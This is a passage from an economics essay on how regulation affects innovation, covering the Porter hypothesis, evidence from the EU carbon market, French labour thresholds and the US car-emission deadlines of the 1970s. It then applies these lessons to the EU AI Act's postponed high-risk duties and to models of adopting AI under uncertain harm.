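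Regulated firms may also hold back from improving pollution control if they expect the regulator to respond by tightening the standard, an argument Jaffe and Palmer cite from R. A. McCain (1978). In the example, a plant that developed the 60-tonne filter might soon face a limit of 40 tonnes. A company that only makes filters has the opposite interest, since a tighter limit brings it customers. A mandate's effect on research can therefore depend on whether regulated firms or their suppliers do the inventing.

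Most theoretical work finds that taxes and permits encourage more research than direct controls do. Jaffe and Palmer mention one exception, a model by David Malueg in which permit trading can give a weaker incentive than a direct control that leads to the same total pollution.

### Three versions of the Porter hypothesis

Much of the research on rules and innovation responds to Michael Porter, a professor at Harvard Business School. In a 1991 essay in *Scientific American*, he argued that strict environmental regulation can help a country's firms compete by prompting them to innovate. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2011) describes this as a reversal of the conventional wisdom that regulation is a cost to business.

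The early evidence consisted mostly of anecdotes. Porter pointed to DuPont, which developed a less harmful substitute for CFCs when governments phased out these ozone-depleting chemicals. Others cited low-solvent paints and changes at Swedish paper mills. Such cases show that a rule can lead to an invention, but people naturally remember the successes. Jaffe and Palmer also complained that nobody had stated exactly what the hypothesis was, and they separated three versions:

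- The weak form holds that regulation stimulates certain kinds of innovation, particularly cheaper ways to comply.
- The narrow form holds that certain types of regulation stimulate innovation, namely those that set a goal and leave firms to choose the method.
- The strong form holds that firms can discover innovations that satisfy the rule and also raise their profits.

The weak form follows from ordinary economics, because a firm that has to buy a safeguard has a reason to look for a cheaper one. But if the firm was already making as much profit as it could, an extra constraint can't increase its profit, so the innovation costs the firm more than it brings in. The strong form therefore requires firms to have been missing profitable opportunities until the rule made them look.

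If the strong form were generally true, a regulator would have little reason to wait for a safeguard to get cheaper, since firms would gain from the mandate even if the safeguard prevented no harm. If only the weak form is true, an early mandate can still be worthwhile, but the regulator has to weigh what firms pay in the meantime against the harm prevented and the later savings.

Jaffe and Palmer also mention a variant in which firms overlook no profitable innovations, but a government that induces innovation early gives its industry a lead in exporting environmental technology. This supports regulating before other countries do, provided those countries eventually want the technology.

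### American compliance spending, research and patents

Jaffe and Palmer compared what American manufacturers spent on pollution control, as recorded in an annual census survey, with how much research they did. The research spending data covered 24 industry groups between 1975 and 1991, and they also counted successful patent applications up to 1989. Both measures included innovation of every kind because the data did not separate environmental research from the rest.

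Jaffe and Palmer compared each industry with itself over time and found that when its compliance spending rose by 10 per cent, its research spending was about 1.5 per cent higher the following year. On this estimate, doubling compliance spending would raise research spending by about 11 per cent. Among industries of similar size, those with higher compliance costs spent less on research. This is mostly because heavy polluters, such as steel mills, also do less research than cleaner industries, such as computer makers.

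The results varied widely across industries. Eight of the 24, including drugs, steel and electronic components, showed a clear positive relationship whether Jaffe and Palmer used the previous year's compliance spending or a five-year average. Fabricated metals showed a clear negative relationship. In some industries the result depended on the measure, and in one group of chemical makers it changed from clearly positive to clearly negative. The estimates for single industries are too unstable to predict how a particular industry would respond to a new rule.

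Patents did not respond detectably. Jaffe and Palmer suggest that the extra research may have been unproductive, or that it may have helped firms comply without producing anything they could patent. They also found no detectable effect in industries that mainly patent new processes, where one might expect regulation to have more effect.

This result is less damaging to the weak form than it may appear. The estimate based on the previous year's spending implies that a 10 per cent rise in compliance spending is unlikely to have increased total patents by more than about 0.2 per cent. But if only 2 per cent of patents concerned pollution control, those patents could have increased by 10 per cent without the total exceeding that limit. Jaffe and Palmer report that Jean Lanjouw and Ashoka Mody, who counted environmental patents separately, found an increase one to two years after compliance costs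 rose.

The patent office also assigns patents to industries by technology, so a car maker's invention may be counted under electronics. Some inventions come from suppliers instead. Paint manufacturers, for example, developed new coatings because regulators had restricted emissions from their customers' factories. The regulated industry's patent count may miss either kind of invention.

Compliance spending is an imperfect measure of how strict a rule is, as Jaffe and Palmer acknowledge, because it also depends on how well firms respond. If an industry quickly finds a cheap way to comply, it reports low spending and looks lightly regulated, even though the study was designed to detect this kind of innovation. A rule so severe that it closes the dirtiest plants can also reduce measured spending. The estimates therefore give modest support to the weak form and can't test the strong one. They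 can't test the narrow form either, because almost none of the rules in force let firms choose how to comply.

### Firms inside and outside the European carbon market

The European Union's Emissions Trading System, introduced in 2005, allowed a better test. It required power stations and large factories to have a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emitted. Firms could choose how to reduce emissions, so this is the kind of rule that the narrow form favours.

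The system covers individual installations above certain sizes, generally including combustion plants with a capacity over 20 megawatts. Two firms of similar size and patenting history in the same country and industry can therefore face different rules because one has a single large boiler and the other has several small ones at different sites. Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016), in *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change*, used these criteria to match regulated firms with similar unregulated ones and compared their patents.

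They found that the system increased low-carbon patenting among regulated firms by as much as 10 per cent, with no reduction in their other patents. This is stronger evidence than the American study's, because a recession or a change in patent law should affect both firms in a pair. It also doesn't rely on what firms say they spent on compliance.

But the system raised low-carbon patenting in Europe as a whole by only about 1 per cent, and Calel and Dechezleprêtre found no effect on firms outside it. The two percentages imply that regulated firms produced about a tenth of Europe's low-carbon patents. A rule can increase innovation in the firms it covers and still do little to lower the price of a safeguard if most of the inventors work elsewhere.

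Surprisingly, unregulated firms did not respond, even though the companies that build turbines and burners should have gained customers. Perhaps the demand was too weak. Permits were often cheap in the early years, and in 2007 their price fell almost to zero because governments had issued too many. The 10 per cent figure is for a new and rather lenient system, and a stricter one might well have had a larger effect.

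### French firms with fewer than 50 employees

Other regulation does reduce innovation. French labour law imposes extra duties on companies that reach 50 employees, such as creating a works council and preparing a formal plan before large layoffs. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) examines how this threshold affected patenting. The sample was 182,347 firms, according to Khodr's summary of the study, *Regulation and Innovation*.

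A firm just below the threshold might avoid innovating. Suppose the duties cost 40,000 euros a year, and a firm with 48 employees could develop a slightly better product that would add 25,000 euros to its yearly profit but require three more workers. Reaching 51 employees would leave the firm 15,000 euros worse off, so it doesn't develop the product. The same improvement would be worth the full 25,000 euros to a firm with 30 employees, which would stay below the threshold, or to one with 80, which already bears the cost. The firm with 48 employees would still pursue an idea that added 250,000 euros and thirty workers, despite the duties.

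Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen found that the share of firms that innovate falls sharply just below the threshold. They also found that firms usually innovate more when demand for their products rises for reasons outside their control, but that firms just below the threshold respond much less. This second test is useful because it doesn't just compare firms of different sizes, which may differ in many other ways.

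The estimate for the whole economy comes from a growth model fitted to the data. In the published version, the rules reduce total innovation by 5.7 per cent. The working paper put the loss at 5.4 per cent, equivalent to a 2.2 per cent cut in consumption, and attributed four-fifths of it to less innovation per firm and the rest to lower entry and too much activity in small firms. The drop below the threshold is observed in the data, but these totals also depend on the model's assumptions about how firms grow and compete.

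The threshold reduced only incremental innovation, meaning improvements to existing technology. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen classed a patent as radical if later patents often cited it or if its text was unusually novel, and they found no negative effect on radical patents. Their explanation, as in the example, is that a firm that expects to pay the cost of crossing the threshold will "swing for the fence" to avoid ending up only slightly above it.

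Losing only incremental innovation may still be serious. A safeguard can get cheaper through many small improvements, each too minor to justify a large fixed cost. A mandate that applies in full once a firm reaches a certain size could therefore discourage some of the research needed to make compliance cheap. Regulators can reduce this risk by increasing duties gradually with firm size.

### Burdens that invention can and cannot reduce

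The French result is consistent with the European one because firms can respond differently to the two burdens. A cleaner furnace reduces the number of carbon permits a company needs, so the permit price gives it a reason to invent one. But a company that invents a better product must still set up a works council when it reaches 50 employees. The labour rules reduce the reward for growth, and most inventions help a firm grow, so the rules discourage invention in general. American pollution rules were closer to the carbon market because research could make compliance cheaper, though firms usually still had to meet the required level of control.

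Automation does help firms deal with the labour rules. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen found that regulation shifted innovation towards automation that replaces workers, as Hicks would have predicted. This presumably allows some firms to expand without hiring a fiftieth employee. But the induced inventions helped firms avoid the rules rather than protecting workers, which was why governments adopted them.

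A mandate for a safeguard usually imposes both burdens: firms have to buy the safeguard, which research can make cheaper, and they have to file reports and admit inspectors, which costs about the same however good the safeguard gets. If reporting and inspections make up most of the cost, an early mandate will do little to stimulate research on the safeguard and may discourage other innovation. If the safeguard itself is the main expense, the European and American studies are more relevant, and they suggest a real but fairly small response.

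### Whether induced research displaces other research

Extra research on a safeguard is worth less to society if it replaces equally useful research on something else. Jaffe and Palmer cite Richard Schmalensee's warning that research on compliance would probably displace more profitable projects. Their own estimates use each industry's total research spending, so if compliance costs caused that total to rise, research on compliance must have grown by more than other research fell.

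Jaffe and Palmer point out that the supply of researchers is more or less fixed in the short run, so more research in heavily regulated industries may mean less elsewhere. This is a further reason to announce a mandate well before it binds.

In *Where Does Energy R&D Come From?* (2012), David Popp and Richard Newell asked whether new energy research adds to other research or replaces it. They found no sign that more energy research drew money away from other sectors. Within firms, however, other patents fell as alternative energy patents rose. The evidence suggested that firms were moving towards more profitable work rather than running out of money for research.

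The kind of research the firms gave up matters as much as the amount. The patents most likely to disappear were for making fossil fuels more productive, such as better methods of exploration and refining. Later inventors cited the alternative energy patents more often, and in a wider range of fields, than the firms' other patents. If citations are a fair guide to value, society gained from the shift even before counting any reduction in pollution. This may not hold for a safeguard added to a useful product, because the displaced research might have improved the product itself.

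The European study detected no displacement within firms, which seems to conflict with Popp and Newell's finding, but it could easily have missed such an effect. Calel and Dechezleprêtre report that the regulated firms in their sample had filed over 25,000 patents, of which 2 per cent protected low-carbon technologies. That is about 500 patents, so a 10 per cent increase adds about 50. Even if all 50 replaced other patents, the firms' other patenting would fall by only 0.2 per cent, which would be very hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. The study is therefore stronger evidence against a large loss of other research than against one-for-one replacement.

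### The evidence in "Mutually Assured Deregulation"

This research has entered the debate about AI. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that countries make themselves less secure when they abandon AI safety rules to win a technological race. He disputes the belief that safety oversight necessarily slows innovation, and offers environmental regulation as perhaps the strongest evidence against it. He writes that a meta-analysis combining the results of 58 international studies confirmed that environmental regulations "consistently drive innovation rather than suppress it".

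The source he cites does not support that sentence. *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018) combined 103 publications, not 58, and examined productivity or competitiveness, not innovation. Its more than 2,000 estimates varied considerably in sign and statistical significance, and were most likely to be statistically indistinguishable from zero.

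The weak form of the Porter hypothesis holds that regulation increases innovation, while the strong form holds that this innovation pays for itself. Evidence for the weak form does not establish the strong one. A firm can invent a much better filter and still be less productive than before the rule, because it now pays for a filter, and standard productivity figures count that expense but not the cleaner air. Jaffe and Palmer noted that several studies had found slower productivity growth under environmental regulation.

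Cohen and Tubb do regard their findings as consistent with the strong form, at least for whole countries. Positive effects were more common in studies of states, regions or countries than in studies of firms and industries. The OECD describes a process that could explain this. Some firms close because they can't cope with a new rule, and more productive firms or newcomers with better technology replace them, so the economy may gain even if the average existing firm does not. But the results are usually insignificant at both levels, which is also consistent with no effect, and the OECD calls the overall evidence inconclusive.

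Another meta-analysis comes much closer to Abiri's claim. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis*, combined 58 papers on environmental regulation and green innovation and found a positive effect overall. Abiri may have confused the two meta-analyses, since the number matches, although he does not cite this one. It would still support only a narrower claim than his, because it covers green innovation, which can increase while other innovation falls. Zhang and colleagues also set out to explain why earlier studies had given mixed results, so Abiri's "consistently" is too strong.

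Zhang and colleagues report that command-and-control regulation, which includes most mandates, was the most consistent and effective type at driving green innovation. They also conclude that flexible regulation fosters innovation, as the narrow form predicts. The two findings are compatible if flexibility helps but a binding requirement matters more. The findings may also reflect differences between the countries and industries that use each type of rule.

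The evidence supports a weaker version of Abiri's broader point. Environmental rules have generally increased research on the problem they address, and studies have not found that they regularly do severe damage to the firms or countries subject to them. Abiri accepts that badly designed rules can be costly, citing American banking regulation after the financial crisis. The evidence doesn't justify telling a regulator that innovation would offset the cost of an early AI mandate. Some regulation reduces innovation, as the French labour rules did, and an AI law consisting mainly of fixed administrative duties could do the same.

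## US car standards of 1970 and the EU's postponed AI duties: deadlines that firms expect to move

To meet a technology-forcing mandate, firms have to spend money years before it takes effect. Announcing the rule early lowers its cost, as in Goulder's simulation of a carbon tax, only if firms believe the announcement. They have reason to doubt it, because a legislature that sets a date can also move it. The commitment problem is a regulator's inability to convince firms that it will enforce an announced rule when the date arrives. The United States and the European Union have both set deadlines and later postponed them. In 1970 the United States ordered car makers to cut exhaust pollution by 90 per cent in about five years, and in 2024 the European Union gave suppliers of "high-risk" AI systems two or three years to meet new duties.

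### A game with two car makers

Suppose two car makers each expect to earn 100 million dollars over the next few years. A new law requires cleaner engines by a fixed date, and developing one costs each firm 30 million. If the regulator enforces the law, a firm without a clean engine has to stop selling cars. The pollution does 150 million dollars of damage, but closing both firms would cost the country 500 million, so if neither has invested when the date arrives, the regulator will postpone the deadline.

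If only one firm has invested, the regulator's choice depends on whether that firm could replace its rival. A small firm couldn't supply the whole country, so the regulator might still postpone. If the firm could expand quickly, the regulator could enforce the law, and the firm would take over business worth, say, $60 million. The table shows the firms' earnings in millions of dollars.

| | Regulator postpones unless both comply | Regulator enforces if either complies |
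|---|---|---|
| Both firms invest | 70 each | 70 each |
| One firm invests | 70 for the investor, 100 for its rival | 130 for the investor, 0 for its rival |
| Neither invests | 100 each | 100 each |

In the first column, a firm earns 100 million by doing nothing and 70 million by investing, whatever its rival does. Both firms foresee the postponement, so neither invests, and the regulator has to postpone. In the second column, investing is better whatever the rival does, so both firms invest and the regulator never has to close either of them.

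Now suppose the first firm to comply could win only 20 million dollars of its rival's business. A firm that invested alone would earn 90 million, less than it would earn by doing nothing, so each firm would invest only if it expected the other to. If a rumour of postponement made each firm doubt that the other would invest, neither would, and the deadline could be postponed as a result.

Even in the second column, the firms would be better off agreeing not to develop clean engines, since each would keep its 100 million. According to a chronology of air-quality law on MIT OpenCourseWare, the American government sued car makers before the 1970 act, alleging similar collusion to keep clean technology off the market. The car makers settled by accepting a judgment that barred them from exchanging unpublished policies on pollution control, but the settlement doesn't prove that the allegation was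 true.

### Firms that are unsure whether the regulator will relent

If firms were certain of relief from a standard, they would invest nothing in meeting it, yet American car makers did install pollution controls in the 1970s. Kleit (1988), in *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations*, explained this by supposing that firms don't know whether the agency or the president will make the final decision. The agency wants to enforce the standard because its budget depends on a congressional committee whose members fought for the standard. The president has to consider the cost to the whole country, but may be too busy or too weak to overrule the agency.

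In Kleit's model, a firm can improve its product early at a cost of aF² or at the last minute at a cost of bH², where F and H are the amounts of improvement and b is usually larger than a. If the firm expects relief with probability P in the final period, it makes this fraction of the early improvement that would be best for society:

(1 − P)(a + b) / (a + (1 − P)b)

If b is three times a, a 50 per cent chance of relief reduces early investment by only 20 per cent, and a 75 per cent chance reduces it by 43 per cent. The firm keeps investing because it would face a very large bill if relief didn't come. An uncertain deadline can therefore keep most of its effect, but it has none when relief is certain.

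This formula treats the chance of relief as fixed. In the earlier period of Kleit's game, a president who can overrule the agency is more likely to do so when firms have invested little, which gives them a reason to invest less. But he may also refuse relief that he would otherwise have granted, because granting it would reveal that he has this power, and firms would then stop preparing for the next standard.

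Kleit's example is the American fuel-economy standard. Car makers asked for relief in 1984 and 1985, and the government granted it only when the affected model years were about to start, too late to redesign a car. A company that had relied on relief and not received it would have had to restrict the mix of models it sold.

### Firms that hold back or hide progress

McCain's point is that firms hold back research when they expect success to bring a tighter standard, which economists call the ratchet effect. Suppose a firm spends 20 million dollars a year on compliance and could halve that with research costing 5 million a year. If the regulator then tightens the standard until compliance costs 18 million, the firm ends up 3 million worse off instead of 5 million better off. It would do better to skip the research, or to keep quiet about a discovery it had already made.

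Yao (1988), in *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control*, analysed technology-forcing rules under these conditions. According to the summary in Puller (2006), *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, an industry that chooses its research jointly will do too little if the regulator doesn't know how much the industry could achieve. The regulator can't tell whether disappointing results come from a hard problem or from a lack of effort.

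Puller then considered firms that compete with each other. An innovating firm still risks a stricter standard, but that standard may now hurt its rivals more than it hurts the firm. He compared a regulator who sets a standard and keeps to it with one who revises it after seeing what firms have invented.

| | Share of pollution removed | Innovation per firm | Share of the possible gain in welfare |
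|---|---|---|---|
| One firm, fixed standard | 0.90 | 0.12 | 98% |
| One firm, revisable standard | 0.77 | 0 | 83% |
| Two firms, fixed standard | 0.98 | 0.10 | 100% |
| Two firms, revisable standard | 0.97 | 0.08 | 99% |

A monopolist that faces a revisable standard stops innovating. Two competitors keep innovating almost as much as before, because if one held back, the other could innovate and prompt a standard that only it could meet cheaply. This depends on each firm keeping its inventions to itself. If 40 per cent of each firm's progress reaches the other, innovation falls by half, and at 80 per cent it stops. Knowledge spillovers are a bigger obstacle to innovation when the regulator can't commit to a standard.

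The 99 per cent figure is too reassuring for a technology-forcing mandate. With Puller's numbers, the regulator would remove most of the pollution even if nobody invented anything, so firms can't hope to have the rule cancelled. The figure is also for two firms with identical costs. If one finds compliance somewhat harder, the regulator eases the standard to keep the market competitive, and the other firm has little reason to innovate. If the difference is larger, the other firm innovates heavily and drives its rival out of business. If it is very large, the regulator gives up regulating.

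There are examples of firms hiding what they can achieve to avoid tighter rules and of firms innovating and then lobbying for them, though firms seldom document the hiding. *Self-Financing Environmental Mechanisms* (Breitscheidel and Gersbach, 2005) cites Weimann's work on a "cartel of silence" among engineers, who prevented tighter rules by not telling the government what they could achieve. Puller reports that advocates of electric cars accused manufacturers of suppressing fuel cells for the same reason, but the accusation is weak evidence because the technology may not have been ready. Whirlpool, by contrast, spent heavily on efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stricter efficiency standards.

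A firm that reveals its progress may still hide that it is seeking patents. Around 1990, the oil company Unocal developed a less polluting petrol. In 1991 it showed California's air regulator that refiners could make such petrol fairly cheaply, and the regulator wrote a standard that overlapped with Unocal's research. Unocal had not mentioned that it was applying for patents. It announced them in January 1995, a year and a half before the standard took effect, and courts later allowed it to collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed them. A regulator who relies on the most advanced firm for evidence that a technique is cheap should therefore ask what that firm will charge others to use it.

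### Inventors who sell to the regulated industry

Suppliers have no reason to hide a good technique, but they also face a commitment problem. *Pollution permits and environmental innovation* (Laffont and Tirole, 1996) models a government that sells pollution permits and an inventor who may develop a clean technique and license it to polluters.

Suppose a permit costs 60 dollars, and the inventor hopes to charge just under that for a licence. Once the technique exists, the government wants every firm to use it at the lowest possible price, so it offers permits for almost nothing. The inventor has to charge even less, and every firm buys a licence. Nobody pollutes, but the inventor earns nothing. Anyone who foresees this won't do the research. A patent doesn't help, because the permit competes with the invention without copying it.

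The result is extreme partly because the government moves first in the model. Laffont and Tirole acknowledge that the inventor might keep some profit if both sides set their prices at the same time. But suppliers face the same risk under a mandate. If a regulator postpones a deadline after a supplier has spent years on a safeguard, the supplier loses its customers just when it needs to recover the cost.

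### The American car standards from 1970 to 1994

The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970 limited emissions of hydrocarbons, carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides from new cars. Each limit was about 90 per cent below what cars then emitted. Manufacturers could choose how to meet the limits, but no technique on the market could do it. The table follows *Milestones in Auto Emissions Control* (1994), a fact sheet from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which administered the law.

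| Pollutant | Limit (grams per mile) | Original date | Date after the last postponement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 1981, at a weaker limit of 1.0 |

The law let the head of the agency suspend the standards for one year if manufacturers were unable to meet them. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes the hearings that the agency held between 1972 and 1975 to decide whether manufacturers could meet them. In 1973 the agency's administrator, William Ruckelshaus, granted a year's suspension but set interim standards for 1975. General Motors' chairman said he was "dismayed" even by the interim standards, according to Time, and Henry Ford II promised to look for ways to soften both the interim and the final limits.

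Congress granted more time in 1974. The EPA fact sheet gives 1978 as the new date for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, while a 1975 article in the Congressional Record gives 1977. According to the article, Ruckelshaus's successor, Russell Train, was considering another year's extension, which probably explains the difference. In 1977, as Breitscheidel and Gersbach recount, manufacturers claimed that the standards would shut down their factories, and Congress postponed the limits again. It also lowered the required cut in nitrogen oxides from about 90 to about 75 per cent.

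Manufacturers nevertheless fitted the first catalytic converters in 1975. These turn hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide in the exhaust into less harmful gases. According to the same article in the Congressional Record, they achieved 83 per cent of the final goal. New cars first met all the amended standards in 1981. Most of that year's cars had oxygen sensors, on-board computers and three-way catalysts, which also remove nitrogen oxides. The original nitrogen oxide limit of 0.4 grams took effect only with 1994 models, 18 years late.

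### How much the 1975 deadline achieved

The law deserves much of the credit for catalytic converters. Drivers gain almost nothing from cleaning their own exhaust, so without a legal duty they had little reason to buy a converter. In 1961, car makers voluntarily fitted cars sold in California with a simple device to control crankcase fumes, but Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007), in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, report that the industry didn't actively develop other devices until California and then Congress required more.

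Lee, Veloso and Hounshell also counted patents on emission control between 1970 and 1998 and concluded that the standards had induced innovation. American firms became more innovative relative to foreign ones. This is evidence for the weak form of the Porter hypothesis, though not for the claim that the inventions paid for themselves. We also can't tell from the patents exactly how much research the standards caused, because we can't observe what would have happened in the United States without them.

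The effect of the date itself is harder to establish. The first catalysts appeared in the year that the law had originally set, which suggests that firms took the deadline seriously even while they lobbied against it. As in Kleit's model, they may have prepared because relief was uncertain. The interim standards also mattered, because they still required firms to make progress when Congress and the agency postponed the final limits. But a law passed in 1970 with a deadline of 1978 might have produced the same converters with less haste. Three-way catalysts also relied on electronics that were improving for other reasons, so a fixed deadline of 1976 might have forced firms to use a worse technique.

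The behaviour of competitors fits the small game fairly well. Nader, in *I Think I Can't, I Think I Can't…*, pointed to tests in which cars from Honda and Toyo Kogyo, the maker of Mazda, already met the 1975 standards. Nader was campaigning against the American companies, but the results came from EPA. In the game's second column, these successes would have made the deadline enforceable. But the two Japanese firms were far too small to replace General Motors, Ford and Chrysler, and Congress was not going to close those companies. Suppliers outside the car industry had no interest in delay, and they developed the core of the three-way catalyst.

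Gerard and Lave (2005), in *Implementing technology-forcing policies*, studied how the 1970 law led to these devices. Their related work from 2002 compared the law with the airbag rules of the same period, when the car-safety regulator required automatic protection for front seats by July 1973 and for all seats by July 1974. The airbag programme repeatedly changed course and failed to meet its goals. Gerard and Lave attribute the difference to credibility. The safety regulator could postpone its own standards, whereas EPA needed an act of Congress to grant any delay other than the one-year suspension. Car makers therefore had more to gain from fighting the safety regulator.

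Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, object that this explanation assumes firms could have developed suitable techniques in time in both cases. Both devices had reached the market by 1975, but that doesn't show how much work car makers and their suppliers still had to do together. Credibility probably helped. The comparison of one industry under two regulators is unusually good, but two cases are too few to separate the effect of credibility from that of engineering difficulty.

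Predictions of ruin were wrong. A report for the California Air Resources Board examined 1975 and 1979 to 1981, the two periods when standards tightened most sharply and required expensive equipment, and found that regulation had only a minor effect on total car sales. This gives regulators reason to check such predictions independently before moving a date, though it doesn't prove that firms could have afforded to meet the original dates, because they had gained years to prepare.

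### The EU's postponed high-risk duties

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, a system is high-risk if it serves certain sensitive purposes, such as choosing job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, or if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Suppliers of these systems have to manage risks, check their data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 for those sensitive uses and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the first date by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by a year, to 2 August 2028.

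When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it argued that applying the duties before standards and supervisory authorities were in place would make compliance needlessly expensive and enforcement less effective. The Act relies on harmonised standards, detailed technical documents that set out how a firm can show that it complies. The European standards bodies had been due to finish them in 2025 but were running late, and several member states had not yet appointed their supervisory authorities.

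This argument has some merit, because a firm that has to comply before the standard exists may build one system of checks and then have to replace it. But the extra time is useful only if the standards bodies and national authorities use it.

In a joint opinion of January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor expressed concern about postponing the core high-risk rules while AI was developing so quickly. They asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as those on transparency. The delay also lets more systems avoid the rules for years, because systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

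The game gives another argument against postponement. A company that prepared for August 2026 paid for compliance before it had to, while a competitor that waited did not. Unless customers value that preparation, the company will be slower to invest before the next deadline. This applies mainly to firms that build or sell high-risk applications, because the duties most relevant to the largest general-purpose models had applied since August 2025 and were not postponed.

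The European case is nevertheless a poor example of firms forcing a regulator to relent. Congress delayed the car standards mainly because manufacturers said they couldn't comply. The Commission's main reason for delay was that standards bodies and governments weren't ready, which no single AI company could have changed through research. Companies do help to write the standards, so they could have caused a delay by working slowly, but the official reasons don't show that they did.

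Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how the postponement changed firms' investment in compliance or safety techniques. One way to measure it would be to compare suppliers of the listed high-risk systems with similar suppliers just outside the list, starting in November 2025, when firms learned that the date would probably move. This would be better than comparing investment before and after the postponement, because spending on AI was growing for many other reasons. Lower investment by the listed suppliers wouldn't necessarily mean that they doubted the new dates, since a firm might sensibly wait for a standard before spending money to meet it.

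### Penalties, permits, prizes and rules for changing dates

The regulator in the game relents because the only penalty is to close the firms. Suppose instead that a firm without a clean engine can keep selling cars but must pay a fee of 40 million dollars. Investing costs 30 million and avoids the 40 million fee, whatever the rival does. If neither firm invests, the regulator can collect the fee without putting anyone out of work, so the threat is more believable. Charging for each car in proportion to how far its emissions exceed the limit also rewards partial progress.

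Breitscheidel and Gersbach propose giving the money to firms that comply. A firm that invests alone then receives its rival's 40 million and ends with 110 million, which makes acting first even more attractive. In their model, this works well when firms compete by choosing how much to produce, but when they compete on price, it can get at most one of the two firms to invest.

Fees don't remove political pressure. Puller notes that the American fuel-economy rules included a penalty that depended on the number of cars sold, and Kleit shows that firms obtained relief from those rules anyway. If a fee is too low, firms can also pay it and continue to do harm. The AI Act already allows fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for breaches of most high-risk duties. European authorities can therefore scale the penalty once the duties apply, but fines of any size can't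 deter firms while the duties are postponed.

Gersbach and Glazer, in *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems* (1999), find that tradable permits can overcome firms' refusal to invest where an emissions tax may fail. One explanation is that a firm that refuses to invest can buy permits from others, so the government doesn't have to choose between closing the firm and cancelling the rule. Gersbach and Glazer add that the permit market may have worked even if the price is low and nobody trades, because every firm has invested. Datta and Somanathan, in *Climate Policy and Innovation in the Absence of Commitment* (2016), find that when each extra unit from the dirty technology costs the same to produce, a quota with tradable permits can induce research but a tax can't.

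These findings seem to contradict Laffont and Tirole's model, in which permits destroy the reward for research. But Gersbach and Glazer's firms invest to reduce their own need for permits, while Laffont and Tirole's inventor has to sell a licence in competition with permits that the government can make cheap. Permits are therefore safer where regulated firms do the research themselves. They also work only where one firm can reduce the harm on behalf of another. Firms can do this with carbon dioxide, but a fairer hiring system at one company does not help applicants whom another company's system has wrongly rejected.

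When inventors are outside the polluting firms, Laffont and Tirole recommend selling options to pollute instead of ordinary permits. Suppose a firm holds an option to emit a tonne for 40 dollars. If nobody invents a clean technique, the firm pays the 40 dollars and emits the tonne. If somebody does, the inventor can charge up to almost 40 dollars for a licence, and the firm leaves the option unused. The option works much like a non-compliance fee that the government has fixed by contract.

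Before the research starts, the government can also agree to buy the invention at a set price, which is similar to offering a prize. In a version of the model where the cost of research rises with the square of the chance of success, the best price is the social gain from the invention divided by 1 + 2λ, where λ is the extra cost to the economy of raising a dollar in tax. If λ is 0.3, the government should offer 62.5 million dollars for an invention worth 100 million. An inventor can enforce such a contract in court, whereas nobody can normally sue a legislature for postponing a deadline. But the government has to be able to describe the invention beforehand, or at least recognise it, which is easier for a device that removes a measurable pollutant than for a general improvement in the safety of AI systems. Someone also still has to make firms use the invention.

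Finally, a law can state in advance when its date may move. The 1970 law allowed a one-year suspension, but firms had to show that they had made good-faith efforts and that effective technology was unavailable. The hearings made the agency study the technology for itself, but Congress could still extend the delay beyond one year by passing another law. Under the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, the duties would have begun automatically six months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were ready, or twelve months after for AI in products. They would have begun by the two dates in the final law in any case. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, which are easier to plan for.

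Unlike an ordinary extension, the Commission's trigger did not let a firm gain more time merely by failing to invest. But firms that help write the standards would have had a reason to finish them late. A safer rule would depend on evidence that no regulated firm controls, such as independent tests of the best available technique, and would keep interim duties in force during any extension, as the American regulator did in 1975. It could also stop extensions once any firm has complied. Firms would believe this only if the government were willing to penalize the others, so the penalty has to be a fee that lets them stay open.

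## Regulating AI while its harms are uncertain: two economic models

A regulator may also postpone a rule because nobody knows yet how much harm the technology will do. Economists have modelled this choice for AI and reached almost opposite conclusions. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) find that an economy should adopt a possibly dangerous technology slowly. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) finds that faster adoption can be better because it reveals harm sooner. They disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about how people discover harm and whether people can stop using the technology after discovering it.

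### Waiting for evidence of safety

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a planner decides when each sector of the economy should switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may be dangerous. If it is dangerous, a disaster eventually happens, meaning that the technology turns out to have harmful uses in many sectors. Sectors that use it then suffer damage every year, and some can't switch back. Schools, for example, may be unable to get rid of chatbots even after learning that they harm students' education.

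The planner learns about the danger simply by waiting. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous technology takes 20 years on average to cause a disaster. A dangerous technology would then have a 63 per cent chance of causing one within 20 years. If 20 years pass without a disaster, the planner's estimate of the chance that the technology is dangerous falls from 20 to 8.4 per cent. The estimate falls equally fast whether every sector uses the technology or none does.

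A sector should switch when

αQ_N − Q_O > μ × λ × η × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N / (ρ − g_N)]

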